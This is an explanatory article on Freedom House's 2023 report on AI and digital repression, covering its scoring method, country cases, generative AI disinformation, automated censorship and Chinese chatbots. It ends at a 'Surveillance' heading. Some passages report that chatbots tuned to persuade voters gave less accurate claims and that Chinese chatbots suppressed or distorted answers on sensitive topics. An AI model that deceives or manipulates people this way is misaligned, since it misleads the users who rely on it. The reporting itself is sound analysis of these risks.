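# Freedom House's 2023 report "The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence": findings, evidence and reception

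## How does Freedom on the Net score countries, and what did it find in 2023?

Freedom House is a non-profit organisation in Washington, DC, that has worked on political rights and civil liberties since 1941. Freedom on the Net, its annual survey of human rights online, covers whether people can get a connection, what they can read and publish there, and what consequences they face for doing so. Freedom House ran a pilot in 2009 and has published a full edition every year since 2011.

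The thirteenth edition, Freedom House's *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), came out on 4 October. It covers 70 countries, home to 88 percent of the world's internet users, and its coverage period runs from June 2022 to May 2023. Allie Funk, Adrian Shahbaz and Kian Vesteinsson (2023), who were on Freedom House's staff, wrote the main essay, which has the same title. They argue that artificial intelligence (AI) has increased the scale, speed and efficiency of digital repression, meaning the use of digital technology to censor, watch, mislead or punish people for political ends.

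The 2023 edition contains country scores, which come from a standard questionnaire about all kinds of online restrictions, and an argument about AI, which rests on separate evidence. Its best-known finding, that global internet freedom declined for the thirteenth consecutive year, is based on the scores.

### How a country gets its score

A country's internet freedom score runs from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free) and is the plain sum of its points on 21 questions, which fall into three groups:

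- **Obstacles to access** (5 questions, 25 points): infrastructure, prices, government shutdowns, and the independence of internet providers and regulators.
- **Limits on content** (8 questions, 35 points): blocking, forced deletion, self-censorship, manipulation of online information, and people's ability to organise online.
- **Violations of user rights** (8 questions, 40 points): laws on speech, arrests, surveillance, violence and hacking.

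Each question is worth between three and six points, with more points for a freer situation. Nearly 100 unscored subquestions guide the researchers. A country is rated Free if it scores 70 to 100, Partly Free if it scores 40 to 69, and Not Free if it scores 0 to 39. Poor infrastructure and high prices can together lower a country's score by at most nine points, so the total depends mostly on how governments, and to a lesser extent companies, behave.

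The points are expert judgements. For each country, Freedom House recruits and trains at least one researcher or organisation to draft a report and propose scores. The researchers then criticise and adjust one another's drafts at a regional review meeting, using set coding guidelines. Freedom House staff check the facts and review all the scores again to make them roughly comparable across countries. More than 85 analysts and advisers took part in the 2023 edition. Freedom House names Mahsa Alimardani of the Oxford Internet Institute in the acknowledgements as the author for Iran, but names nobody for China or Russia. It keeps some researchers anonymous for their safety.

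Three subquestions in this scheme cover uses of AI, though only the one on surveillance mentions it by name. When researchers score blocking and filtering (six points), they consider whether the state buys advanced technology, or makes providers buy it, to automate censorship. For the manipulation of online information (four points), they consider whether officials covertly use people, companies or automated systems to amplify a favoured narrative. For state surveillance (six points), they consider whether state actors use "artificial intelligence and other advanced technology" without appropriate oversight.

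Those three questions are worth 16 points in total, but this overstates the weight of AI. The blocking question has five subquestions, the manipulation question six and the surveillance question ten, and most of them concern older practices such as blocking whole platforms, bribing journalists or searching phones by hand. Researchers give each question a single score, so the published scores don't show how much of a lost point, if any, was due to AI.

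### Iran and Sri Lanka

Iran's score fell the most in the 2023 edition, from 16 points in 2022 to 11. Its score for access fell from 7 to 6, for content from 5 to 4, and for user rights from 4 to 1. Between the two assessments, protests began in September 2022 after Jina Mahsa Amini, a young Kurdish woman, died in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her for allegedly wearing her hijab improperly.

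In Freedom House's *Iran*, the country report for 2023, each of five questions drops from 1 to 0, with a stated reason for each:

- **Shutdowns.** Authorities cut or disrupted connections in response to the protests. On 21 September 2022 they restricted mobile networks across the country for about 12 hours. Daily mobile curfews, often eight hours long, continued into early October, and from February 2023 several provinces lost service every Friday, around the protests that followed prayers.
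- **Manipulation of information.** The state used its network of "cyberbattalions" to discredit journalists and activists and to draw attention away from the crackdown. Fake accounts linked the protests to Kurdish armed groups, as if they were a separatist revolt.
- **Penalties for online activity.** Authorities arrested more people for protest-related posts than in recent years, and executed several people in part for what they had put online. Two of them, hanged in May 2023, had run or contributed to Telegram channels promoting atheism.
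- **State surveillance.** The news site The Intercept and Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, published investigations of SIAM, a program with which Iran's telecommunications regulator can track phones and slow an individual user's connection.
- **Violence and intimidation.** The authorities' treatment of internet users during the protests included fatal violence, and rape and other torture in detention.

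AI is not among the stated reasons. Freedom House took the surveillance point away because of evidence that the authorities intercept data, access encrypted communications and track phones. The surveillance section of the country report does mention reports that authorities used facial recognition to identify protesters and women without hijab, and an unverified claim by managers of the Iranian messaging app Rubika that they use AI to remove "immoral" content.

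Two features of Iran's scores help in interpreting the rest of the survey. First, Iran lost its surveillance point when journalists and researchers exposed a system that may well predate the coverage period, so a score can fall because existing surveillance has become known. Second, a country that already has 0 on a question cannot lose more points on it. In September 2022 authorities blocked Instagram and WhatsApp, the last big international platforms still open in Iran, but the country's blocking score was already 0 out of 6 and did not change. It would also have stayed the same if Iran had fully automated its censorship that year. The most repressive governments, which are arguably the most likely to use AI for censorship, have the fewest points left to lose.

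Sri Lanka had the largest gain, and here too much of the change came from the timing of events. Its score was 48 in Freedom House's *Sri Lanka*, the country report for 2022, which covered a year in which the government briefly blocked social media during mass protests over an economic crisis. The 2023 score was 52. Funk and colleagues attribute the improvement to the authorities not repeating the April 2022 block. This benefited Sri Lankans but required no reform, because a temporary restriction had dropped out of the twelve-month window. At least one of the four points came from wider internet access, which led Freedom House to raise the infrastructure score from 2 to 3.

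### What a thirteenth year of decline means

Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, scores fell in 29 countries, rose in 20 and stayed the same in the other 21. Freedom House's published method explains how to score a country but doesn't define a global decline or give a formula for measuring one, so the term could refer to this count or to a fall in the average score.

Freedom House probably counts a year as one of decline when more countries' scores fell than rose, though it never says so outright. The subheading of its press release, *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Are Amplifying a Crisis for Human Rights Online* (2023), announces the thirteenth year of decline "as conditions deteriorated in 29 countries and improved in 20 others". *Internet Freedom in the Asia-Pacific Region Declined in 2023* (2023) uses the same construction for a single region, with seven countries down and three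 up. Funk and colleagues write that scores on the content manipulation question have fallen more on average over ten years than those on any other question, but they give no such average for the overall score.

The average score can hardly have changed. It was about 52 across the 70 countries in 2023. The five largest declines total 18 points, and the other 24 declining countries each lost one or two. Sri Lanka gained four points, and the other 19 improving countries each gained one to three. Given these limits, the average fell by at most about 0.6 of a point or rose by at most about a quarter of a point.

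The thirteenth year of decline reflects how many countries got worse, with very little information about how much worse they got. A country that loses one point counts as much as Iran, which lost five, and a small country counts as much as India. The 70 countries are also not a random sample of the world. Freedom House chose them to illustrate improvements and declines in a variety of political systems, which is a sensible way to build a survey. Thirteen declines in thirteen editions also imply that the first decline was measured between the 2009 pilot and the 2011 edition.

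The trend is hard to attribute to chance, because more countries have declined than improved for many years in a row. But this is a weaker claim than "global decline" may suggest, since it doesn't mean that scores have fallen steeply.

### Rankings and the largest falls

In 2023 Freedom House rated 17 countries Free, 32 Partly Free and 21 Not Free. About 17 percent of the world's internet users live in the Free countries. The table lists selected scores from across the range.

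| Country | Score in 2023 | Place among 70 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 94 | 1 | Free |
| Estonia | 93 | 2 | Free |
| United States | 76 | joint 9 | Free |
| India | 50 | joint 41 | Partly Free |
| Russia | 21 | 66 | Not Free |
| Iran | 11 | 68 | Not Free |
| Myanmar | 10 | 69 | Not Free |
| China | 9 | 70 | Not Free |

Iceland ranked first for the fifth year in a row, and China ranked last for the ninth. China's score fell by one point. Myanmar, under military rule since a coup in 2021, lost two points and finished one point above China.

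The Philippines had the largest fall after Iran, dropping four points to 61. In June 2022 the outgoing president, Rodrigo Duterte, used an antiterrorism law to block 27 websites, including several critical news outlets. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., left the blocking order in place and in October signed a law that requires Filipinos to register their SIM cards under their real names, which undermines anonymous communication.

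Belarus, Costa Rica and Nicaragua lost three points each. A Belarusian court sentenced two leaders of TUT.by, the country's largest independent media outlet, to 12 years in prison for their reporting. Nicaragua's government had imprisoned people partly for online criticism, and it made them choose between staying in prison and going into exile without their citizenship. A Catholic bishop who refused to leave was sentenced to 26 years, partly for broadcasting prayers on social media about the persecution of clergy. Costa Rica remained one of the freest countries in the survey, in fourth place with 85 points. Its score fell under a new president, Rodrigo Chaves Robles, whose government harassed journalists and other critics. His health minister resigned in February 2023 after it emerged that she had paid someone to harass reporters at three news outlets.

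None of the explanations for these falls depends on AI. They involve court sentences, blocking orders and a hired troll, which are all old methods. Funk and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that while chatbots held the public's attention, people around the world faced "a surge of crude digital repression", with Iran as the clearest case. In its press release, Freedom House makes the stronger claim that innovations in AI "contributed to" the thirteenth year of decline. AI may have contributed in some country among the 29, but the largest falls don't support the claim, and the scoring method could not isolate such a contribution.

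### The Key Internet Controls

In addition to scoring each country, Freedom House records whether any of nine kinds of restriction, called the Key Internet Controls, occurred there at least once during the coverage period. The restrictions have to concern political, social or religious content.

| Control | Countries out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Arrest, imprisonment or prolonged detention of internet users | 55 |
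| Progovernment commentators manipulating online discussion | 47 |
| Blocking of websites | 41 |
| Physical attacks on internet users, including killings | 41 |
| Technical attacks on government critics or human rights groups | 33 |
| Blocking of social media or communication platforms | 22 |
| New law or directive increasing censorship or punishment | 21 |
| Deliberate disruption of internet or mobile networks | 16 |
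| New law or directive increasing surveillance or restricting anonymity | 12 |

The totals for arrests and website blocking were the highest Freedom House had recorded. Shutdowns were less common, but they occurred in populous countries. Freedom House estimates that 46 percent of the world's internet users live in countries where authorities disconnected networks.

Because a single occurrence is enough for a country to be counted, these totals measure how widespread a practice is, not how intense it is. One arrest over a post in an otherwise free country counts the same as mass imprisonment. Countries with the same number of controls can therefore have very different scores. India had eight of the nine controls, as many as Iran and Russia, but it scored 50 while they scored 11 and 21. China had all nine, even Iceland had one, and Argentina had none.

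None of the nine controls is specific to AI. One of them, the use of progovernment commentators to covertly manipulate online discussion, counts whether or not the commentators use AI tools. The edition's headline figures on AI, such as the 16 countries where someone used generative AI to mislead or smear, come from neither the record of these controls nor the scores.

Funk and colleagues also count the countries where authorities both arrest people widely for online activity and impose prison terms of several years, which gives some idea of severity. The number rose from 18 in 2014 to 31 in 2023.

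### The editions since 2023

The annual declines have continued. In the 2024 edition, China and Myanmar shared last place, as Iran International reported, and Iran was next with 12 points. Iran's score rose to 13 in the 2025 edition of Freedom House's *Iran*. All of the gain since 2023 was in access, which rose from 6 points to 8, while limits on content stayed at 4 and user rights at 1. Network disruptions had become less severe, but Iranians were no safer when they spoke online. A major shutdown in June 2025 didn't affect the score because it came just after the edition's coverage period.

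The United States' score stayed at 76 in 2024, fell to 73 in the 2025 edition, and was still 73 in 2026. In *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, Vesteinsson (2026) attributes the drop to restrictions on civic space.

The 2026 edition, which covers June 2025 to May 2026, recorded the sixteenth consecutive year of decline. Iran's score again fell the most, and the country joined China and Myanmar among the worst environments in the world. Its government imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days in January, during a violent crackdown on protests, and then cut most of the population off for about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked the country in February. The second shutdown was the longest nationwide one in the survey's history. Georgia, which had 76 points in 2023, dropped from Free to Partly Free. Estonia was the freest country covered. Bangladesh improved the most for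 the second year in a row, after a mass uprising removed Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in August 2024, and had its first year without an internet shutdown since 2016.

Freedom House assessed only 38 countries for the 2026 edition and paused its coverage of 34 others. Vesteinsson counts 16 declines and 8 improvements, which are not directly comparable with the 29 and 20 in 2023. The similar percentages of countries that declined, about 41 percent in 2023 and 42 percent in 2026, are weak evidence of a steady rate. Freedom House selected the 38 to represent a range of regions, regimes and types of control, and the countries it left out might have moved quite differently. Comparisons of one country with itself are more reliable, since the index still consists of 21 questions.

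## Does the report show that generative AI worsens disinformation?

The report only partly shows that generative AI worsens disinformation. Freedom House found that in at least 16 of the 70 countries it covered, someone had used generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt) to mislead people about politics or society. It did not measure how many people saw this material or whether it changed anyone's mind. Later research supports the idea that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce in bulk, but there is much less evidence that it has helped campaigns reach more people or change election results.

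### The argument

Freedom House first describes a disinformation industry that predates generative AI. In at least 47 countries, progovernment commentators used deceitful or covert methods to manipulate online discussion, double the number a decade earlier. Governments often hire them through private firms, which lets officials deny involvement and makes campaigns harder to trace. In Angola, for example, the Israeli company Mind Force was behind a network of accounts that supported the ruling party, and an employee publicly disclosed that the government was a client.

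Freedom House argues that consumer AI tools are cheap and easy to use, so anyone with a financial or political motive can produce false content in large amounts. Existing networks of hired commentators and firms can then distribute it, so AI doesn't need to replace them. Freedom House describes an early example, Team Jorge, an Israeli firm that journalists exposed in 2023. Its platform could reportedly write text from keywords and promote it through fake accounts. In Kyrgyzstan, where political parties hired bloggers and high-school students to post propaganda, one group reportedly paid $350,000 for an AI-generated bot network that created 150 fake profiles a day.

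The evidence for the first step is good, but it also shows that manipulation spread widely without generative AI. ChatGPT can't explain a doubling over ten years, because OpenAI released it only in November 2022, halfway through the coverage period. Part of the doubling may reflect a larger survey. It grew from 37 countries in 2011 to 65 in 2014, according to Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025).

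The last step is mostly a forecast. Freedom House writes that the networks "will undoubtedly increase their reliance" on AI tools, but its wording about the present varies. It titles the chapter "Generative AI Supercharges Disinformation", while in the key findings it says only that AI "threatens to supercharge" it. The 2023 evidence best fits the wording of a graphic in the same edition, where Freedom House describes the technology as "slowly beginning to enhance" such campaigns.

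### What the 16 countries have in common

Freedom House counted a country if, during the coverage period, someone used AI tools that can generate images, text or audio to distort information on political or social issues. The published definition sets no minimum audience and requires no link to a government. The 16 countries counted are not the same 16 that had network shutdowns.

In the report's examples, a mixed group of users spread fabricated content. In the United States, accounts affiliated with the campaigns of Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis, rivals for the Republican presidential nomination, shared AI-generated content to damage the opposing candidate. One video placed three fabricated images of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, who led the federal response to COVID-19, next to three genuine photographs. In Brazil, a deepfake, a convincing fabrication usually made with AI, circulated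 before the October 2022 run-off. In it, a trusted news outlet appeared to report that President Jair Bolsonaro was leading the polls. In France, an AI-manipulated image of police beating an elderly man circulated during protests in March 2023. Freedom House doesn't identify who made the Brazilian or French fakes.

The essay discusses examples but doesn't list all 16 countries. Its text and graphics point to Brazil, France, Nigeria, Pakistan, the United States and Venezuela. *Angola entre os países com mais discursos pró-governo manipulados online*, an article on the Angolan technology news site Menos Fios, adds Canada, China and the United Kingdom. The essay also mentions India and Ethiopia, but the dispute in those cases was over whether anyone had used AI at all.

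The figure of 47 therefore counts countries where people covertly worked in a government's favour, while the 16 includes uses of generative AI by governments' opponents and anonymous pranksters. To support the argument, Freedom House would also need to count the countries where progovernment networks themselves were using generative AI, and it doesn't give that number. It also gives no comparable count for the previous year, so the 16 can't show how fast the practice was growing.

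Freedom House considers 16 a likely undercount. Journalists and fact-checkers struggle to confirm that content is AI-generated, partly because many AI companies don't require labels. They also struggle to trace it to a creator. An undercount is plausible, especially for uses that attract little attention. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025), for instance, examines AI-generated profile pictures, which can make a fake account look real without any false claim for a fact-checker to review. But people can also mistake a genuine recording for a fake, producing a false positive.

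Freedom House also says that actual use may still have been low because governments and their contractors need time to adopt a new technology, and because the early tools worked best in English.

### Nigeria, Venezuela, Pakistan and Tamil Nadu

During Nigeria's elections in February 2023, an AI-manipulated audio clip spread on social media that seemed to implicate an opposition presidential candidate in a plan to rig the vote. Freedom House writes that the clip "threatened to inflame" partisan hostility and existing doubts about the electoral system. This is a judgement about risk, and Freedom House gives no figure for how many Nigerians heard or believed the clip. Political actors also used older methods in the same election. They paid influencers, one reportedly as much as $45,000, to spread false stories linking candidates to militant or separatist groups. Freedom House does not say in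 the essay whether the clip or the older methods did more harm.

The Venezuelan case most closely matches the three-step argument, because a government's own media distributed the content. In early 2023, state outlets shared videos in which AI-generated presenters from a nonexistent international news channel praised the economy. The videos were made with an online tool from the company Synthesia that turns a script into footage of a realistic presenter.

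Freedom House at first described Synthesia as the producer of the videos and the creator of the fake channel, House of News Español. On 21 November 2023 it corrected the web version of the essay, but the PDF edition still carries the original wording. Clients had made the broadcast with Synthesia's tool, which the company said violated its terms of service. The correction doesn't affect the finding about Venezuelan state media, but it changes who was responsible. It also weakens the sentence introducing the case, which still says that AI companies "are already being enlisted" for state-linked campaigns. Preventing customers from breaking a company's rules requires different remedies from stopping a company that works for a propagandist.

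The same passage gives some evidence on the reach of videos from Wolf News, another invented broadcaster, which promoted the Chinese Communist Party to Americans. Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, linked them to Synthesia's technology. The videos were of poor quality and did not reach a significant audience.

In May 2023, Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan in conflict with the military-backed establishment, posted a video that included an image of a woman fearlessly facing riot police. Freedom House calls the video AI-generated. Gizmodo's *Generative AI Is the Newest Tool in the Dictator's Handbook* describes a clip of supporters chanting Khan's name that ends with a still of the woman, so perhaps only the still was AI-generated. Khan was trying to show that Pakistani women stood with him. The video was misleading and fits the definition of a case, but it is a poor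 example of AI strengthening a repressive state because Khan was himself a target of the authorities.

Later events in Pakistan and Belarus make the distinction clearer, because government opponents there used synthetic media to get around restrictions on real people. *The Struggle for Trust Online* (Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker, 2024), the main essay of the next edition, describes how Khan's party used an AI avatar to deliver speeches that he had written in prison. Belarus's opposition invented an AI-generated candidate, Yas Gaspadar, and joked that he could speak freely without risking arrest.

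In the fourth case, recordings leaked in April 2023 captured Palanivel Thiagarajan, a prominent politician in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, disparaging party colleagues. He said the clips were machine-generated, but independent researchers concluded that at least one was authentic. Freedom House uses the episode to illustrate the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once fakes are common.

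For this harm to occur, listeners need only know that convincing fakes exist, regardless of the quality or reach of any particular deepfake. It can also leave the truth unresolved. In Ethiopia, state-affiliated media released audio that supposedly tied a militia to the killing of a ruling-party politician. One organisation alleged that someone had manipulated the audio with AI, and a fact-checking group then accused that organisation of being fake.

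Thiagarajan clearly tried to benefit from the liar's dividend, but Freedom House offers no evidence on whether the public believed his denial. Experiments suggest that such denials sometimes work. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested them on more than 15,000 American adults in five studies. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but largely failed to when people had seen it on video.

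The cases show that generative AI had entered political deception in very different settings, but not that it worked better than existing methods. Freedom House itself writes that AI tools "may never replace" older tactics entirely, and its Turkish example shows why. Before the 2023 election there, a widely circulated video, spliced together from existing clips, falsely showed an outlawed Kurdish militant group supporting the opposition candidate, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan promoted it as substantially true while appearing to acknowledge that it might have been doctored. His endorsement and a large progovernment media system gave the crude edit more exposure than Wolf News got from its synthetic presenters.

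### The forecast and the 2024 elections

The 2024 elections were an early test of the forecast. Funk and her co-authors found that people frequently used generative AI to create false and misleading content in the year to May 2024. Before Rwanda's election, for example, a network of accounts spread AI-generated messages and images in support of President Paul Kagame. But Funk and her co-authors also concluded that the technology did "not yet seem to have dramatically enhanced the impact of influence operations", and that the available evidence suggested a minimal effect on election results. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had interrupted several campaigns linked to Russia, China, Israel and Iran that used ChatGPT alongside conventional methods. The campaigns had reached few people and drawn little response.

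That is a considerably weaker claim than "supercharges", from the same organisation only a year later. But Funk and colleagues added that researchers have great difficulty detecting these campaigns and identifying AI within them. Platforms had made this harder by restricting access to data. Meta, for instance, closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. A lack of detected effects is therefore weaker evidence than it would be with good monitoring.

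Two other reviews from 2024 reached similar conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined 78 uses of AI in elections collected by the magazine *WIRED*. They found no deceptive intent in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta (2024), in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation on elections, politics and social topics that its fact-checkers rated during major elections. Neither review used a random sample of what voters saw. *WIRED* could collect only cases that people had noticed, and Meta's fact-checkers review a small part of what users post. Both reviews were probably most likely to miss fluent AI-written text.

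### Cheaper production and stronger persuasion

The forecast was more accurate about cost and volume. In the 2025 edition, Freedom House reports that AI has helped to automate influence operations, "lowering their cost and increasing their efficiency". Before Ghana's presidential election in December 2024, a network of bots used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the governing New Patriotic Party. Operators of imitation news sites often mass-produce articles with AI to make the sites look like substantial publications. After the Kashmir terrorist attack of April 2025, influencers and commenters with government ties in both India and Pakistan posted large amounts of inflammatory AI-generated material, which Freedom House says drowned out reliable news. The 2023 essay had predicted that established networks would distribute synthetic material in this way.

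The 2025 edition also includes evidence that manipulation doesn't always increase as AI improves. Angola, one of the 2023 examples, scored slightly higher, partly because government-linked manipulation appeared less common. Freedom House attributes the long fall in scores on the manipulation question mainly to paid commenters, automated accounts and pressure on online news outlets. Most of the survey's 15 years came before generative AI was widely available.

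*Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer evidence about what changes when a propaganda operation adopts AI. It compares articles from DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, before and after the site began using OpenAI's GPT-3. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. These findings support the cost argument better than anything in the 2023 essay, but the study covers only one site and doesn't establish that more people read it.

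Even fairly old models can write effective propaganda. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took articles from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns and had GPT-3 write new ones making the same points. In their survey of 8,221 Americans, about 24 percent of people who had read no article agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 44 percent of those who read the GPT-3 version. The AI text was nearly as persuasive, which is enough to matter if it costs far less to produce.

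Conversations with AI chatbots may be more persuasive than articles or fake videos, but the 2023 essay hardly discusses them. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Manufacturing Deceit* comes closer to the subject, describing how AI tools could build profiles of individuals from social media data and tailor content to them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by as much as 51 percent. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

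In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. These effects are large for political persuasion and are the strongest reason to think the forecast could still come true. But the participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot as part of a study, and an influence operation would first have to find people willing to do so.

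## How does the report say AI makes censorship and surveillance cheaper?

Freedom House's central argument about censorship is that AI reduces both the labour of finding and removing speech and the public anger that visible censorship provokes. It says software can remove posts at a speed and scale that human censors can't match, and that people are less likely to notice precise removals. There is reasonable evidence that AI saves labour, although censorship software seems to work worst in a crisis, when governments need it most. The claim about public anger is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it.

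### Labour and public anger

China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, and they posted far more than people could review by hand. WeChat, Weibo, Douyin and other big platforms therefore adopted AI tools, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026). These tools scan text, photos and videos in real time and can suppress a post before it spreads.

Undemocratic leaders must weigh the benefits of online controls against the public anger they cause, a trade-off Freedom House calls the digital dictator's dilemma. Everyone who uses a platform notices when the government blocks it, including people with no interest in politics, but when a single post disappears, often only its author notices, and the author may blame the company. Freedom House argues that automated removal "masks the role of the state in censorship" and so may ease the dilemma.

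This reasoning resembles the work of Margaret Roberts, a political scientist whom Freedom House credits as an influence on the essay. *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) summarises her 2018 framework, in which some censorship works through fear, so people have to know about it. Governments can also make information harder to reach or bury it under propaganda. These methods are less likely to cause a backlash because they work even if people don't know about them. Quiet removal by software would have the same advantage, but it wouldn't deter people, since those who don't know that the state censored a post don't learn what to avoid saying. That may be one reason automation hasn't replaced arrests.

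The Singapore article also cites an argument that opaque censorship of nonpolitical content makes people used to repression. If so, a government might also avoid anger by censoring broadly, and the precision that Freedom House emphasises would matter less.

Freedom House is inconsistent about how sure it is. It says in one passage that automation "may ease" the dilemma, but in another that AI has already allowed censorship that is harder to detect, "minimizing public backlash". The essay offers no survey or comparison between countries to support the stronger claim.

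### Why repression can make censorship software worse

Eddie Yang, another political scientist whom Freedom House credits, used the phrase "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" for a different problem. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), he argues that the more a state represses people, the worse its AI should perform, because people who fear punishment hide their opinions and their posts give the software fewer examples of dissent to learn from.

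Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes how Yang tested this. He took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. Yang found that AI became less accurate at censorship as earlier censorship and repression increased. The drop was larger during crises, when people say things they had previously kept to themselves. Training on more censored data barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

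Yang now calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023), published in the same month as Freedom House's essay, concludes that data from democracies is valuable to repressive governments building AI.

Yang's result limits the argument that AI saves censors labour, but doesn't refute it. Software that misses some dissent can still do most of a censor's routine work, and a government can keep human reviewers for the rest. Software may also miss less dissent now than it did in 2023, because large language models learn from text from around the world, including uncensored Chinese writing, the kind of data that improved Yang's model.

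### Laws that push platforms to automate

Governments can make platforms automate moderation and shift much of the expense to them, rather than build the software themselves. According to Freedom House, a law can require automated moderation outright, or it can set deadlines too short for human reviewers to meet.

India is the main example of a country that requires platforms to moderate with AI. Freedom House says India's Information Technology Rules require large social media platforms to use AI-based moderation tools on broad categories of speech, such as content that could undermine public order, decency or the country's sovereignty. The requirement also covers content that officials have previously ordered removed.

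In early 2023, Indian authorities ordered YouTube and Twitter to restrict access within the country to a BBC documentary about communal violence in Gujarat while Narendra Modi, now prime minister, led the state government. The order meant that the rules also required both platforms to scan automatically for other posts sharing the film. A single order could therefore lead to any number of removals.

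The case supports the labour argument better than the argument about public anger. People knew about the order, and students in Kolkata screened the film in January 2023, so automation could at most have hidden the removal of individual copies. Freedom House also doesn't say how many posts the scanning found or removed.

Vietnam and Nigeria both set deadlines for removing content. Vietnamese regulations from August 2022 allow the Ministry of Public Security to block platforms that don't remove "toxic" content within one day of being notified. Freedom House argues that this threat encourages platforms to remove too much, at a pace that only automation can achieve. Vietnamese authorities have since explicitly demanded that companies use AI to remove such content. In Nigeria, a code of practice from October 2022 gives companies 48 hours to remove content after a government agency notifies them.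 Nigeria had earlier blocked Twitter for seven months after it removed a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari appeared to threaten separatists with violence.

Companies don't always need automation to meet a deadline. In both countries the deadline runs from when officials notify a company, so someone has already found the content, and an employee can easily delete one post in a day. Companies need software when notices arrive in large numbers or when they have to search for everything in a category, as when Vietnamese authorities reportedly made Meta remove all criticism of certain Communist Party officials. Freedom House doesn't say how many notices companies receive in Nigeria, and says it is unclear how far the authorities have enforced the code since Bola Tinubu was elected president in February 2023.

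In February 2026 the Indian government cut the time companies have to remove content flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three, as part of a law on labelling AI-generated material. Vesteinsson argues that three hours leaves little time for careful evaluation, so platforms will tend to remove too much.

Freedom House's count of countries with such laws differs between versions of the essay. The PDF gives 22 in both the key findings and the main text, while the web version gives 21 in the key findings and 22 in the main text. The published correction covers only the Synthesia videos and doesn't explain the difference.

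The discrepancy of one country matters less than the limits of the count. It covers countries where the law pushes platforms to automate moderation, so a country could qualify because of a code that nobody enforces, and it doesn't measure how many posts were removed. It also doesn't show how much automation the laws caused. Platforms use these systems around the world, partly to detect child sexual abuse and spare human moderators from viewing violent material. Several companies were also cutting moderation staff in 2022 and 2023 for financial reasons, and Freedom House suggests that they hoped AI would fill the gap. Even systems built with good intentions make mistakes, especially with slang and languages other than English, so they may remove legitimate political speech without any instruction from a government.

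### Chatbots as a way around censorship, or a part of it

Chatbots could make censorship harder. ChatGPT and similar products are trained on data from the global internet, including material that authoritarian governments suppress, so people might get information from a chatbot that they can't find on a local website. Freedom House presents this as a possibility and gives no figures on how many people use chatbots this way.

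The report has more evidence of how governments reacted to chatbots. In February 2023, Chinese regulators ordered the technology conglomerates Tencent and Ant Group to block access to ChatGPT through their services. Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese store to comply with local rules. Vietnamese officials warned citizens not to use ChatGPT, saying that it distorted facts and smeared the state.

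China also requires Chinese companies' chatbots, such as Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, to follow strict content controls and promote "core socialist values". Their training data must meet the Communist Party's definitions of truth and objectivity. Freedom House found that Chinese chatbots refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and repeated the party's claims about Taiwan.

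Censoring a chatbot could take very little work. Censors on a social network have to deal with each new post, but a developer who changes a chatbot's training or filters affects all its later answers. Users may also not notice the censorship, because an incomplete answer is harder to spot than a missing post or a blocked page.

*Inside the Black Box* (2026) describes a later study from Stanford and Princeton, published in *PNAS Nexus*, in which researchers asked four Chinese and five American models 145 politically sensitive questions, repeating the experiment more than 100 times. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave inaccurate answers 22 percent of the time, while no American model exceeded 10 percent. The difference persisted when the researchers asked the questions in English. The article takes this as a sign of deliberate intervention, since gaps in Chinese-language training data alone would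 probably matter less in English.

A US congressional committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported a much higher figure. It found that DeepSeek altered or suppressed its output on sensitive subjects in 85 percent of cases, according to a post by Taiwan's foreign ministry reproduced in Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025). The two percentages aren't comparable, because an answer can leave something out without being inaccurate. The committee and the ministry also both have political reasons to emphasise Chinese censorship. Both findings still support Freedom House's prediction that authoritarian governments would make chatbots reinforce existing controls. The *PNAS Nexus* results also give some support to Freedom House's more hopeful claim, because the American models answered the same questions more accurately and would be useful to anyone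 in China who could reach them.

States can also influence AI models without giving developers orders. Yang and Roberts point out that censorship and propaganda make online text more uniform, which can affect models built in democracies. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power or more data won't be enough to solve this problem.

### Surveillance

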